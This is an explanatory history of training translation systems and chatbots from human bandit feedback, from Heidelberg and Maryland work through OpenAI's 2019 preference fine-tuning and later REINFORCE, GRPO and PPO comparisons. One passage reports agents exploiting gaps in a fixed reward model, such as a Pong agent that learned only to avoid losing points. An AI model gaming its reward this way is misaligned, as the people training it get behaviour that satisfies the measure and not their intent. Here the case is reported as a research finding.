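# Learning from human bandit feedback in machine translation and dialogue before OpenAI's 2019 language-model fine-tuning

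## Training a translator or chatbot without correct answers

Learning from human bandit feedback means training a language system on people's judgements of its own output. The system produces one translation or reply, a person scores it, and training makes that output more or less likely in future, depending on the score. The system is never shown the correct answer. University researchers worked on this for machine translation and chatbots between 2015 and mid-2019. In September 2019 OpenAI published a method for tuning a language model on human preferences, an early form of what is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for what it does, without examples of what it should have done.

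### How the models write, and how they normally learn

Most of the systems in this history are sequence-to-sequence models: neural networks that take in one string of words and put out another. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built an influential early one at Google for translating English into French. One network, the encoder, reads the source sentence and compresses it into a long list of numbers. A second network, the decoder, writes the translation word by word. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary (80,000 French words in this case), given the source sentence and the words it has already written. It adds one word, then repeats the step until it produces a special end-of-sentence symbol. The probability of a whole translation y for a source sentence x is the product of the word probabilities:

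p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The decoder can sample, drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same sentence may be translated differently on a second try. Or it can look for the most probable translation overall, usually by beam search, which keeps a few promising partial translations at each step and drops the rest. A system that always shows its single best guess gets no feedback on the alternatives. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model's probability distribution over possible outputs a policy.

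A chatbot can work the same way. *Batch Policy Gradient Methods for Improving Neural Conversation Models* (2017) gives the example of customer service, where the input is the conversation up to the customer's last question and the output is the reply.

The normal way to train a translator or chatbot is to show it correct answers. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le used 12 million pairs of English sentences and French translations, and adjusted the network to raise the probability of the French sentence in each pair. A human translation used this way is called a reference translation. Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis from Heidelberg University, points out two weaknesses. During training the decoder predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference, but in use it must continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Training also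 rewards the prediction of single words, while evaluators score whole sentences.

Both weaknesses led researchers to try reinforcement learning even where they had plenty of references. They let the model write a translation, scored it automatically against the reference and used the score as the reward. The setup resembles bandit learning, but the problem is easier because a researcher with a reference can score as many alternative translations of a sentence as computing power allows.

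People can answer the same remark in many acceptable ways, so a chatbot rarely has a single correct answer to learn from. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a chatbot on helpdesk conversations and film subtitles by having it predict the next sentence, even though the next line of a film is only one of the acceptable replies. They reported that it conversed fairly well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function".

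### What BLEU and TER measure

Nearly all the translation results in this literature come as BLEU or TER scores. Both compare a system's output with a reference translation, and a worked example shows how. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, took this reference:

*Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times*

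and this system output:

*This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times*

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, counts how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference, for sequences of one to four words. Here 10 of the 12 single words match (the reference has only one "the", so the second earns nothing), 6 of the 11 pairs, 3 of the 10 triples and 1 of the 9 four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four fractions and multiplies it by a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of. With c for the length of the output and r for that of the reference:

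BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The example scores 0.323, which most papers would print as 32.3, and higher scores are better. The 2014 English–French system scored 34.8 on its whole test set, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system, the older type.

TER (translation edit rate) measures errors, so lower is better. It is the smallest number of edits that would turn the output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words. The example needs four edits: move "this week", replace two words to get "Saudi Arabia", and insert "American". The reference has 13 words, so the TER is 4/13, or 31%.

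Apart from the missing "American", the output means the same as the reference, yet it scores poorly on both measures. As Snover and colleagues note, the scores mean little except when comparing one system with another. BLEU also poses a problem for bandit learning, which needs a score for every sentence. Papineni and colleagues designed it for a whole collection of sentences, and a single sentence often has no matching four-word sequence, which makes the product zero. Researchers therefore "smooth" the sentence-level version by replacing zero counts with small numbers.

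### One score for one output

The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines has to find out which pays best by pulling one arm at a time, and each pull shows only what that machine pays. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) traces the mathematical study of this problem to Robbins in 1952 and gives online advertising as the modern case. A website can record whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it displayed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. It has to balance exploration (trying a new advertisement to learn how well it does) against exploitation (showing the one that has done best so far). In translation, each possible output is an arm. The system proposes one translation and receives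 a score for it, but receives no correct translation and no scores for the alternatives.

Translation is a hard bandit problem partly because it has so many arms, or possible outputs. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) gives the example of a 20-word sentence and a 50,000-word vocabulary. Any word can fill any position, so there are 50,000²⁰ possible outputs, or about 10⁹⁴, and the system receives a score for only one. Almost all of them are gibberish, but that helps only if the system can already rule them out. The score also covers the whole sentence, so a translation with one bad word and nineteen good ones gets a middling score that doesn't show which word was bad.

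For this reason, researchers in practice did not begin with an untrained network. Nguyen and colleagues describe the usual set-up as first training a passable system on whatever reference translations exist, then improving it with bandit feedback. Learning "without correct answers" is therefore a second stage, and it relies heavily on the first, which concentrates the probability on sensible sentences. A typical use is to adapt a system trained on parliamentary debates to news or product descriptions, where references are scarce.

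Sokolov and colleagues say that learning from partial information, such as ratings, should not be expected to beat learning from full information, such as reference translations. The main advantage of bandit feedback is that it is cheaper to collect. A bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than produce one, and people who speak only one of the languages can give some useful ratings. Corrections of machine output (post-edits) are also expensive and require skill. Facebook already invited its users to rate machine translations from one to five stars, so a company like it could collect feedback at almost no cost. Bandit feedback can also be used where nothing richer is available. For example, someone listening to a live translation of a speech might be able to rate a sentence quickly but could hardly correct it.

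For the first few years, most experiments used no human raters. Researchers instead computed a score from a reference translation hidden from the learner and used it in place of a human judgement. This simulated feedback is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but it doesn't test how well real people rate. The experiments therefore could not settle how much a system learns from easily collected human ratings, or whether those ratings are a good substitute for correct answers.

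### RLHF and its precursor in games and robotics

OpenAI's 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues) set out the procedure that later became familiar. It starts with a language model already trained on a large body of writing to continue text. The model produces four continuations of the same input, and a person picks the best. The researchers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of output people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The reward model can score millions of these without a person judging each one. A deduction from the reward, called the KL penalty, grows as the language model's output distribution moves away from that of the original model. People can also keep judging new outputs during training,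 in which case the researchers retrain the reward model on the new judgements.

The reward model and the comparisons came from work outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play seven Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the game score or the robot task's built-in reward. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. While the agent acted and learned from the reward model's predictions, the person kept comparing pairs of clips, and the system refitted the reward model to all the choices so far. It did this using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two clips' rewards into the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

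The robots trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari agents, trained on 5,500 comparisons, had more mixed results. They clearly learned in most games but failed to get past the first level of Qbert. The best-known demonstration was of backflips, which people can recognize but which had no obvious reward formula. A one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

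"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reported two findings that bear directly on the language work. People gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, whereas most of the translation research relied on scores. And when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the agents sometimes learned to exploit gaps in the reward model. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. Much of the translation and dialogue research also had to use feedback collected in advance.

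### Who worked on language, and when

The translation research centred on Heidelberg University, where the main researchers were Stefan Riezler, Artem Sokolov and Julia Kreutzer. The group's first bandit method, which Kreutzer's thesis dates to 2015, re-ranked the candidate translations of an older statistical system. By 2017 the group had moved on to neural models. At about the same time, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber developed a neural method at the University of Maryland, and took particular care to make their simulated raters as erratic as real ones.

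*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition that Amazon and Heidelberg organised. Each entrant's system proposed one translation per sentence and received a single number as feedback. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017) describes Maryland's entry.

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used star ratings and search behaviour from real eBay users. They described their work as the first real-world application of methods for improving neural translation with human feedback. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, recruited university students to judge translations under more careful conditions and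 trained a reward model on their judgments.

*Batch Policy Gradient Methods for Improving Neural Conversation Models* applied reinforcement learning to chatbots in 2017, before the eBay study. In 2019, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, a team based mainly at the MIT Media Lab, put more than 40 chatbots online and trained a new one on the reactions that people showed in conversation without being asked for a rating. Their paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, appeared in July, about two months before OpenAI's.

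These groups and OpenAI drew on each other's work unevenly. The 2017 paper on games and robots cites none of the Heidelberg or Maryland work, though the Heidelberg researchers were citing that paper by 2018. The 2019 OpenAI paper cites Heidelberg, Maryland and MIT. It cites the work of Jaques and colleagues as the model for its KL penalty, but follows Christiano and colleagues in asking people to choose between outputs. The earlier dates of the translation and dialogue research therefore don't show that it influenced OpenAI. They also leave open which parts of language-model RLHF already existed in that research before September 2019, and whether anyone had combined them in one system.

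## Updating a model from one score per output

Bandit Structured Prediction was the Heidelberg group's first method for learning from scores. "Structured" means that the output has many interdependent parts, like the words of a sentence. Sokolov and colleagues developed the method in 2015 for phrase-based translation, which builds sentences from short stored phrases. Two years later the group replaced the phrase-based model with a neural network and kept most of the rest of the method.

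### One round of learning

A phrase-based system describes each candidate translation with a list of numbers called features. One feature measures how probable the English is under a language model, another counts its words, and others measure how far it reorders the source sentence. Each feature has a weight. With φ(x, y) for the features of translation y of sentence x, and w for the weights, the system assigns each candidate the probability

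p_w(y | x) = exp(w · φ(x, y)) / Z_w(x)

Here w · φ(x, y) is the weighted sum of the features. Z_w(x) adds up the exponentials for all the candidates, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Learning repeats four steps:

1. Observe a source sentence x.
2. Sample one translation ỹ at random, according to the probabilities p_w(y | x).
3. Receive a loss Δ(ỹ) for that translation, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst).
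4. Update the weights: w ← w − γ Δ(ỹ) (φ(x, ỹ) − φ̄(x))

The learning rate γ scales the step, and φ̄(x) is the average of the candidates' features, weighted by their probabilities. The bracket measures how the sampled translation's features differ from this average. If the translation was longer than average and received a high loss, the update lowers the weight on length. The step grows with the loss and is zero for a perfect translation. Sampling provides both exploration and exploitation because it picks probable translations often and improbable ones occasionally.

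### Where the update comes from

The method tries to minimise the expected loss, the average loss that users would report if the system went on sampling translations with its present weights:

J(w) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y Δ(y) p_w(y | x)

The term p(x) is the frequency with which sentence x turns up. Nobody can compute this sum, because it needs a score for every possible translation of every sentence. But one score is enough to estimate its gradient, the direction in which a change in the weights raises J fastest. Only p_w depends on the weights, and a standard identity from calculus gives ∇p_w = p_w ∇log p_w, so

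∇J(w) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p_w(y | x) Δ(y) ∇log p_w(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over sentences and translations drawn the same way the system draws them, so the value from a single draw, Δ(ỹ) ∇log p_w(ỹ | x), is a noisy estimate that is correct on average. For this kind of model, log p_w(y | x) equals w · φ(x, y) − log Z_w(x), and the gradient of log Z_w(x) is φ̄(x). The gradient of log p_w(ỹ | x) is therefore φ(x, ỹ) − φ̄(x), the bracket in step 4. The update has a minus sign because it changes the weights to reduce the expected loss.

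The loss is just a number that multiplies the rest of the update. The method never has to differentiate it, so it can come from a formula or from a person. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of update a policy gradient. Ronald Williams named this form of it REINFORCE in 1992.

Sokolov and colleagues also proved that the procedure converges, using a theorem that Polyak and Tsypkin published in 1973. The main conditions are that the updates point downhill on average, that they stay bounded in size, and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, for example as 1/t after t rounds. The expected loss then settles at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. This point might be the best solution or a much worse local minimum, because the expected loss has many dips and flat stretches. The guarantee covers sentences the system has never seen, since J averages over all the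 sentences that might turn up, but it doesn't specify how many scores the system will need.

### The first experiment

The experiment adapted a French–English system from European Parliament proceedings (Europarl) to news commentary. The Europarl system produced 5,000 candidate translations for each sentence, and bandit learning adjusted the 15 feature weights that rank them. The researchers simulated the feedback, using 1 minus the smoothed sentence-level BLEU score against a hidden reference translation as the loss.

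BLEU on a separate set of news sentences rose from 25.79 to 27.05. Tuning the same weights on news references gave 28.54, so bandit learning achieved a little under half of that improvement. For comparison, the researchers also adapted an existing method, dueling bandits, which nudges all the weights in a random direction, compares the top-ranked translations under the old and new weights, and keeps the change if the new translation scores higher. It reached 27.31 but needs two scores per sentence.

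The result showed that the method works but uses a lot of feedback. To set 15 weights, the bandit learner made 100 passes over about 43,000 sentences and received about 4.3 million scores. The system tuned on references used 1,057 sentences and did better. Collecting 4.3 million scores from human raters would have been impractical, and much of the group's next work aimed to reduce that number.

### Subtracting the average reward

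A system can learn more from each score, with little extra computation, by comparing it with the average so far. Suppose the scores are rewards, where higher is better, and a model chooses among three translations of a sentence, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each translation has one adjustable number, its logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that logit. When the system samples B, the gradient of log p(B) is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for B's logit, −0.5 for A's and −0.2 for C's.

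Say B earns a reward of 0.8 and the average reward so far is 0.5. The difference, 0.3, multiplies the gradient. At a learning rate of 1, the logits change by −0.15 for A, +0.21 for B and −0.06 for C, and the new probabilities are

- A: 0.5 × e^(−0.15) / 0.989 = 0.435
- B: 0.3 × e^(0.21) / 0.989 = 0.374
- C: 0.2 × e^(−0.06) / 0.989 = 0.190

where 0.989 is the sum of the three numerators. B has gained at the expense of both alternatives, though the system has learned nothing about either of them.

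Now suppose that B was a poor translation and earned only 0.2. Without the subtraction, the multiplier is 0.2. Because this is positive, the update reinforces a bad output, raising B's probability from 0.3 to 0.349. With the subtraction, the multiplier is −0.3 and B's probability falls to 0.235.

Learning still works in the long run without a baseline, because good outputs get bigger boosts than bad ones and the probabilities must sum to 1. Subtracting a constant baseline b from the score leaves the average update unchanged. The difference is b Σ p(y) ∇log p(y), which equals b times the gradient of Σ p(y), and that gradient is zero because the sum is always 1. But a baseline makes single updates point the wrong way less often, which matters when each one requires a human judgement.

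The 2015 method used losses and had no baseline, so it had the opposite error. Any loss above zero lowered the probability of the sampled translation, even if the translation was very good.

### Learning from pairs of outputs

In *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* (2016), Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues noted that the original method would need "impractically many rounds of user feedback" and relied on absolute scores, which are arguably harder for people to give than comparisons. They proposed showing the user two translations of the same sentence and asking which is better.

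The system draws the two from different distributions:

p_w(⟨yᵢ, yⱼ⟩ | x) = p_w(yᵢ | x) × p_₋w(yⱼ | x)

The second factor flips the sign of every weight, which reverses the ranking, so yᵢ tends to be a translation that the system ranks high and yⱼ one that it ranks low. If the user agrees that yᵢ is better, the loss is 0 and the weights don't change. If the user prefers yⱼ, the loss is 1 in the binary version, or the difference between the two translations' losses in the continuous version. The learning objective is the expected loss over pairs. The update has the same form as before, but uses the difference φ(x, yᵢ) − φ(x, yⱼ) instead of the features of a single translation.

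Each comparison changes the translation system directly, without the reward model that OpenAI and DeepMind used for games and robots. This makes the method simpler, but it uses each judgement for only one update. It would also make real users spend much of their time reading translations that the system ranks near the bottom.

The researchers compared this method with the original one and with a cross-entropy method, which divides the score by the probability of the sampled output. They tested all three on translation, text classification, handwriting recognition and finding noun phrases, always with simulated feedback. The table gives the number of rounds each method took to reach its best result on development data, followed by its score on the test set. M stands for million.

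| Task and measure | Expected loss | Pairwise preference | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from a fixed list (BLEU, higher is better) | 3.8M; 26.89 | 1.2M; 27.45 | 1.2M; 27.63 |
| Translation with a new search after each update (BLEU, higher is better) | 0.37M; 26.67 | 0.115M; 27.33 | 0.281M; 27.13 |
| Text classification (error, lower is better) | 2.0M; 0.031 | 0.5M; 0.083 | 1.1M; 0.035 |
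| Handwriting recognition (error, lower is better) | 14.4M; 0.261 | 9.3M; 0.332 | 37.9M; 0.257 |
| Noun phrases (F1, higher is better) | 7.5M; 0.923 | 4.7M; 0.914 | 5.9M; 0.891 |

Pairwise learning was fastest or tied for fastest on every task, and Sokolov and colleagues concluded that it was the most promising method for real interactive use. It also beat the expected-loss method in quality on translation, but on the other three tasks it stopped sooner at a worse result, with more than twice the error in text classification. Even its best case in translation took 115,000 comparisons, while the Atari agents needed 5,500.

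Its speed was surprising because standard theory predicts that the cross-entropy method, which has a convex objective, should need the fewest rounds. To find the reason, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) examined the noise in the updates in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*. In translation, at equal learning rates, the variance was about 35 for cross-entropy, 0.0003 for expected loss and 0.00004 for binary comparisons. Cross-entropy's variance is probably so high because the method divides by the probability of the sampled output, so a rare output causes a very large update.

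Low noise explains the translation results well but the noun-phrase results less well. For noun phrases, the researchers used the continuous version of pairwise learning, which finished in fewer rounds than the expected-loss method even though its updates were noisier (0.03 against 0.01). Sokolov and colleagues say only that low variance "possibly explains" the speed.

### The same update in a neural network

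Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the method to neural translation. The derivation still holds because it does not assume a particular kind of model. With θ for the network's parameters, the gradient estimate is Δ(ỹ) ∇log p_θ(ỹ | x), which the usual training software can compute. Instead of choosing from a fixed list of candidates, the decoder samples a translation word by word, and log p_θ(ỹ | x) is the sum of the words' log-probabilities. The single score therefore multiplies every word's gradient, so a wrong word in a good sentence is reinforced with the same weight as the correct words.

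Models for noun-phrase chunking and handwriting recognition had learned from bandit feedback alone, starting with all their weights at zero. A neural translator first had to be trained on reference translations. But if that training concentrates the probability on one output, the model keeps sampling that output and doesn't find a better one.

The researchers trained their starting model on 1.6 million sentence pairs from Europarl and adapted it to two new domains, news commentary (40,000 sentences) and TED talks (153,000). Hidden references again supplied the feedback, this time through gGLEU, a relative of BLEU designed for single sentences. They also added the average-reward baseline. These are the BLEU scores of the version that splits rare words into smaller pieces:

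| Training | News commentary | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Europarl only | 27.20 | 24.35 |
| Bandit learning, no baseline | 30.09 | 28.54 |
| Bandit learning with average-reward baseline | 31.28 | 30.24 |
| References from the new domain only | 23.01 | 32.81 |

The gains were 4.08 points on news and 5.89 on TED talks, whereas the best phrase-based system had improved by less than 2 points. Subtracting the average reward accounted for between one and two points of the gain. Kreutzer and colleagues give the same explanation as the worked example, which is that without the subtraction the model takes a small step towards even a poor translation.

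Where references were available, training on them worked better than learning from bandit feedback. Continuing to train the starting model on the 40,000 news references brought its score to 33.31, two points above the bandit result. On TED talks, a model trained only on the talks' references, without Europarl, also beat the bandit learner. The bandit learner's one advantage was that adapting to news reduced its performance on parliamentary text less. Its score there fell from 31.81 to 29.88, while the model trained further on references fell to 27.14.

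Reaching a score of 31.28 on news still took about 755,000 scored translations, or roughly 19 passes over the same sentences. All of this feedback came from a formula that always gives the same translation the same score, and human raters are less consistent.

Pairwise learning was harder to transfer to neural models. In a phrase-based system, reversing the weights reverses the ranking of whole translations, all of which are at least reasonable. A neural decoder generates one word at a time, and reversing its word distribution makes it output the least likely word in a vocabulary of about 30,000. A whole sentence of such words is unrelated to the source. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore reversed the distribution at only one random position and sampled every other word normally, which gave a slightly damaged but readable translation to compare with the normal one.

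Pairwise feedback helped somewhat on news, with gains of up to 1.79 points. Performance peaked after 8,000 to 22,000 comparisons, whereas learning from single scores took hundreds of thousands. On TED talks the gains were only 0.20 to 0.26 points and not statistically significant. One possible reason is that the method compares a translation with a version containing one implausible word. This may mostly teach the model to avoid implausible words, which it already does, and little about how people speak in TED talks. The same group had recommended pairwise feedback in 2016, but it got its best neural results from absolute scores, at least when those scores were perfectly reliable.

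### A whole output as a single action

Early RLHF for large language models usually used PPO (proximal policy optimization) instead, an algorithm OpenAI had developed for games and robot control. In the standard setup, PPO treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far, and it clips updates that would change the model too much. PPO often requires holding four models in memory at once: the language model, its original version, the reward model and the critic.

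Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that most of this was unnecessary. Kreutzer, by then at the AI company Cohere, co-wrote the paper. The reward model scores only finished answers, and adding a token only makes the text one token longer, whereas a move in a game can have unpredictable results. So the whole answer can count as one action and the prompt as the only situation, which is the bandit formulation. The paper cites the 2017 work from Heidelberg and Maryland for this.

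Researchers had avoided REINFORCE for language because its updates are noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the poor results came from models with weak starting points. A well-trained language model already puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so the updates are much less noisy. Their tests with PPO support this. Reward rose as PPO relied less on the critic's predictions to reduce noise, and removing the clipping did no harm.

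They then compared the algorithms on summarising Reddit posts and on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, using models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each answer against one from the dataset. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia model) | Dialogue (Llama model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
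| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE with a running average, essentially the method used in 2017, beat PPO each time. The margin on the Llama model probably overstates REINFORCE's advantage. PPO's answers there averaged 16 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE, so PPO may have been badly tuned. DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on preference pairs without reinforcement learning, beat REINFORCE in both dialogue comparisons.

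The best results came from RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which, unlike a single running average over all prompts, accounts for how hard each prompt is. If the running average is 0.5 and the best achievable answer to a hard prompt earns 0.4, the update makes even that answer less likely. RLOO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. If four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best has a baseline of 0.4 and the worst a baseline of 0.6.

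That is no longer strictly bandit feedback, because the system receives scores for several alternatives. A reward model can easily score them all, but human raters would have to judge each one, which is the extra work the Heidelberg group had hoped to avoid.

### Critics dropped and brought back, 2025–2026

Comparing answers to the same prompt became standard through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the multiplier differs from RLOO's only by a constant factor. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely gave up critics after R1. *REINFORCE++* (2025) takes the baseline from the whole training batch instead of from one prompt's answers.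 *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes training on complete multi-step tasks with a variant of GRPO.

Some of this work explicitly adopts the bandit view. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats each complete answer as one arm of a bandit and cites the same two papers from 2017. *SPPO* (2026) recasts mathematical reasoning as a "Sequence-Level Contextual Bandit" and uses the predicted chance of solving each problem as that problem's baseline. In mathematics and programming, however, the reward usually comes from an automatic check of the answer or code, rather than from the human feedback for which the Heidelberg group developed the update.

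One reward for a long answer still does not show which tokens earned it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In 2017 the answer was a sentence of at most 50 words. Now a model that works on a computer for dozens of steps may produce tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, and critics are being used again for such tasks.

Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs and found that the better choice depends on how many outputs go into each update, how heavily PPO relies on its critic's predictions, and how long and complex the task is. In short mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by about two to three percentage points with 4 or 16 outputs per update, and GRPO matched or beat it from 1,024 upwards. When models carried out long tasks by typing commands into a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128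 or 512 outputs. The two were level only at 2,048, where GRPO needed 18 to 29% less computing. PPO had some advantage because its critic had access to the reference answers or the grading tests, which a system learning from users' ratings would not have.

Given these results, dropping the critic in favor of a simple baseline still makes sense when samples are plentiful, as they are when a machine scores them. But when samples are scarce or expensive, a critic can help the model learn more from each one.

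In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) went back to one output per prompt, partly because a group of long tasks has to wait for the slowest one and partly because a system in real use often gets feedback on only one attempt. Their method, which helped train the open model GLM-5.2, relies on a carefully trained critic. A model trained with it solved 29.8% of the problems on a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 27.0% for an improved GRPO. They also tried replacing the critic with the average of each prompt's eight most recent rewards, which is similar to the 2017 baseline. That version learned reasonably well but finished far behind the one with the critic.

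## Experiments with simulated raters

Kreutzer writes that before the eBay study of 2018, researchers had tested bandit learning for translation only in simulation. The simulated score was usually sentence-level BLEU.

Researchers had little choice but to simulate raters, because the algorithms needed so many ratings. The Heidelberg group's neural translators needed hundreds of thousands of scores, and researchers also have to repeat each run to choose a learning rate and to check that a gain isn't luck. A formula returns a score immediately, which matters when the system updates itself before translating the next sentence. Researchers can also use the same formula to rate every algorithm they compare. Nguyen and colleagues used simulation to test whether learning from ratings was feasible, before anyone paid for a full user study.

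Simulation also removed most of the difficulties of using human raters. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that in all the earlier work they knew of, the learner received exactly the score it was supposed to maximise. Real raters may use different criteria from those of the evaluation measure. They use coarse scales such as one to five stars, they disagree with each other, and some are consistently harsh or generous. Heidelberg University's *Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a set of course slides, adds that changing a system while people are using it raises concerns about safety and stability. A simulation cannot test these concerns because nobody depends on the translations.

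### A critic that predicts the score

Nguyen and colleagues trained neural models to translate TED talks from German and Chinese into English. Each model first learned from about 190,000 reference translations. It then made one pass over about 165,000 source sentences, sampling one translation of each and receiving one score for it.

Their algorithm, advantage actor-critic, refines the average-reward baseline. Instead of subtracting the same running average from every score, it subtracts a critic's prediction, based on the source sentence and the words written so far. With V(ŷ<t, x) for the critic's prediction just before word t, and R(ŷ) for the score of the finished translation, the gradient estimate is

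Σₜ (R(ŷ) − V(ŷ<t, x)) ∇log p(ŷₜ | ŷ<t, x)

The critic learns from the same scores by reducing its squared error, Σₜ (V(ŷ<t, x) − R(ŷ))².

Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.5 until the system writes a wrong fourth word, then predicts 0.3, and the rater gives 0.3. The wrong word gets a multiplier of −0.2, so its probability falls. The later words get a multiplier of zero because the rater's score matches the critic's prediction after the mistake. But the first three words also get −0.2, although they were correct. The critic therefore helps to locate the error only if its predictions are good, and even then it doesn't single out the wrong word.

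Nguyen and colleagues had first tried an existing type of critic that estimates the value of every possible next word. It had worked for other researchers when the critic could read the reference translation and received a reward after each word, but they could not get reasonable results from it with no reference and a single score at the end. They also note that such a critic often overestimates the value of words the system has rarely tried, and their system had 50,000 words to choose from. A critic that predicts one value for the text so far avoids most of this problem.

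### Making the rater less perfect

To imitate human raters, the researchers distorted the BLEU score s before the learner received it. They used three formulas, each modeling one way human ratings differ from a precise score.

The simulation makes ratings coarser by rounding each score s, which lies between 0 and 1, to round(g × s) / g before the learner receives it. If g is 5, the only possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If g is 1, the rater can only say yes or no.

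**Variance.** The researchers took 7,200 translations that several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had each rated from 0 to 100. They treated the average rating of a translation as its true score and measured how far individual ratings strayed from it. The workers agreed most about very bad and very good translations. For a true score s on this scale, the simulated rating comes from a normal distribution with mean s and variance λσ(s)², where

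- σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 if s is below 50
- σ(s) = −0.67s + 67 otherwise

Setting λ to 1 reproduces the spread of human ratings. The standard deviation is then about 6 points for a translation with a true score of 10 and about 33 points for one with a true score of 50.

**Skew.** The learner receives s^ρ instead of the score s. The rater is harsh if ρ is above 1 and generous if it is below 1. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.008 if ρ is 4, and 0.74 if ρ is 0.25.

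This was the most realistic simulation of its time, but it still made learning easier than it would be in practice. The random errors averaged zero, so they canceled out over many sentences. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably depend on the sentence as well as on its true score. The Mechanical Turk workers could also see a reference translation, which users of a translation service don't have. The researchers trained the critic on undistorted scores before bandit learning began, so its estimates of quality were accurate from the start.

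### Gains with perfect and imperfect scores

With undistorted scores, one pass of bandit learning improved both translation systems. The table compares that pass with one more pass of ordinary training on the reference translations of the same sentences.

| Language pair and BLEU measure | Starting model | Change after training on references | Change after bandit learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, per sentence | 38.26 | +0.07 | +2.82 |
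| German–English, held out | 24.94 | +1.48 | +1.82 |
| Chinese–English, per sentence | 32.79 | +0.36 | +1.08 |
| Chinese–English, held out | 13.73 | +1.18 | +0.86 |

Per-sentence BLEU is the average score of the translations the system samples during the bandit pass. Held-out BLEU is the score on separate test talks, where the system always outputs its most probable next word.

The per-sentence results overstate the benefit of bandit learning because over 95% of the sentences in the bandit set had already appeared in the supervised training set. Nguyen and colleagues say in a footnote that gains on these sentences mainly show how well a model uses ratings to improve translations it has made before. The overlap also weakens the comparison with training on reference translations. The starting models had already made about ten passes over their training set, so another pass over mostly the same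 references could hardly improve them much.

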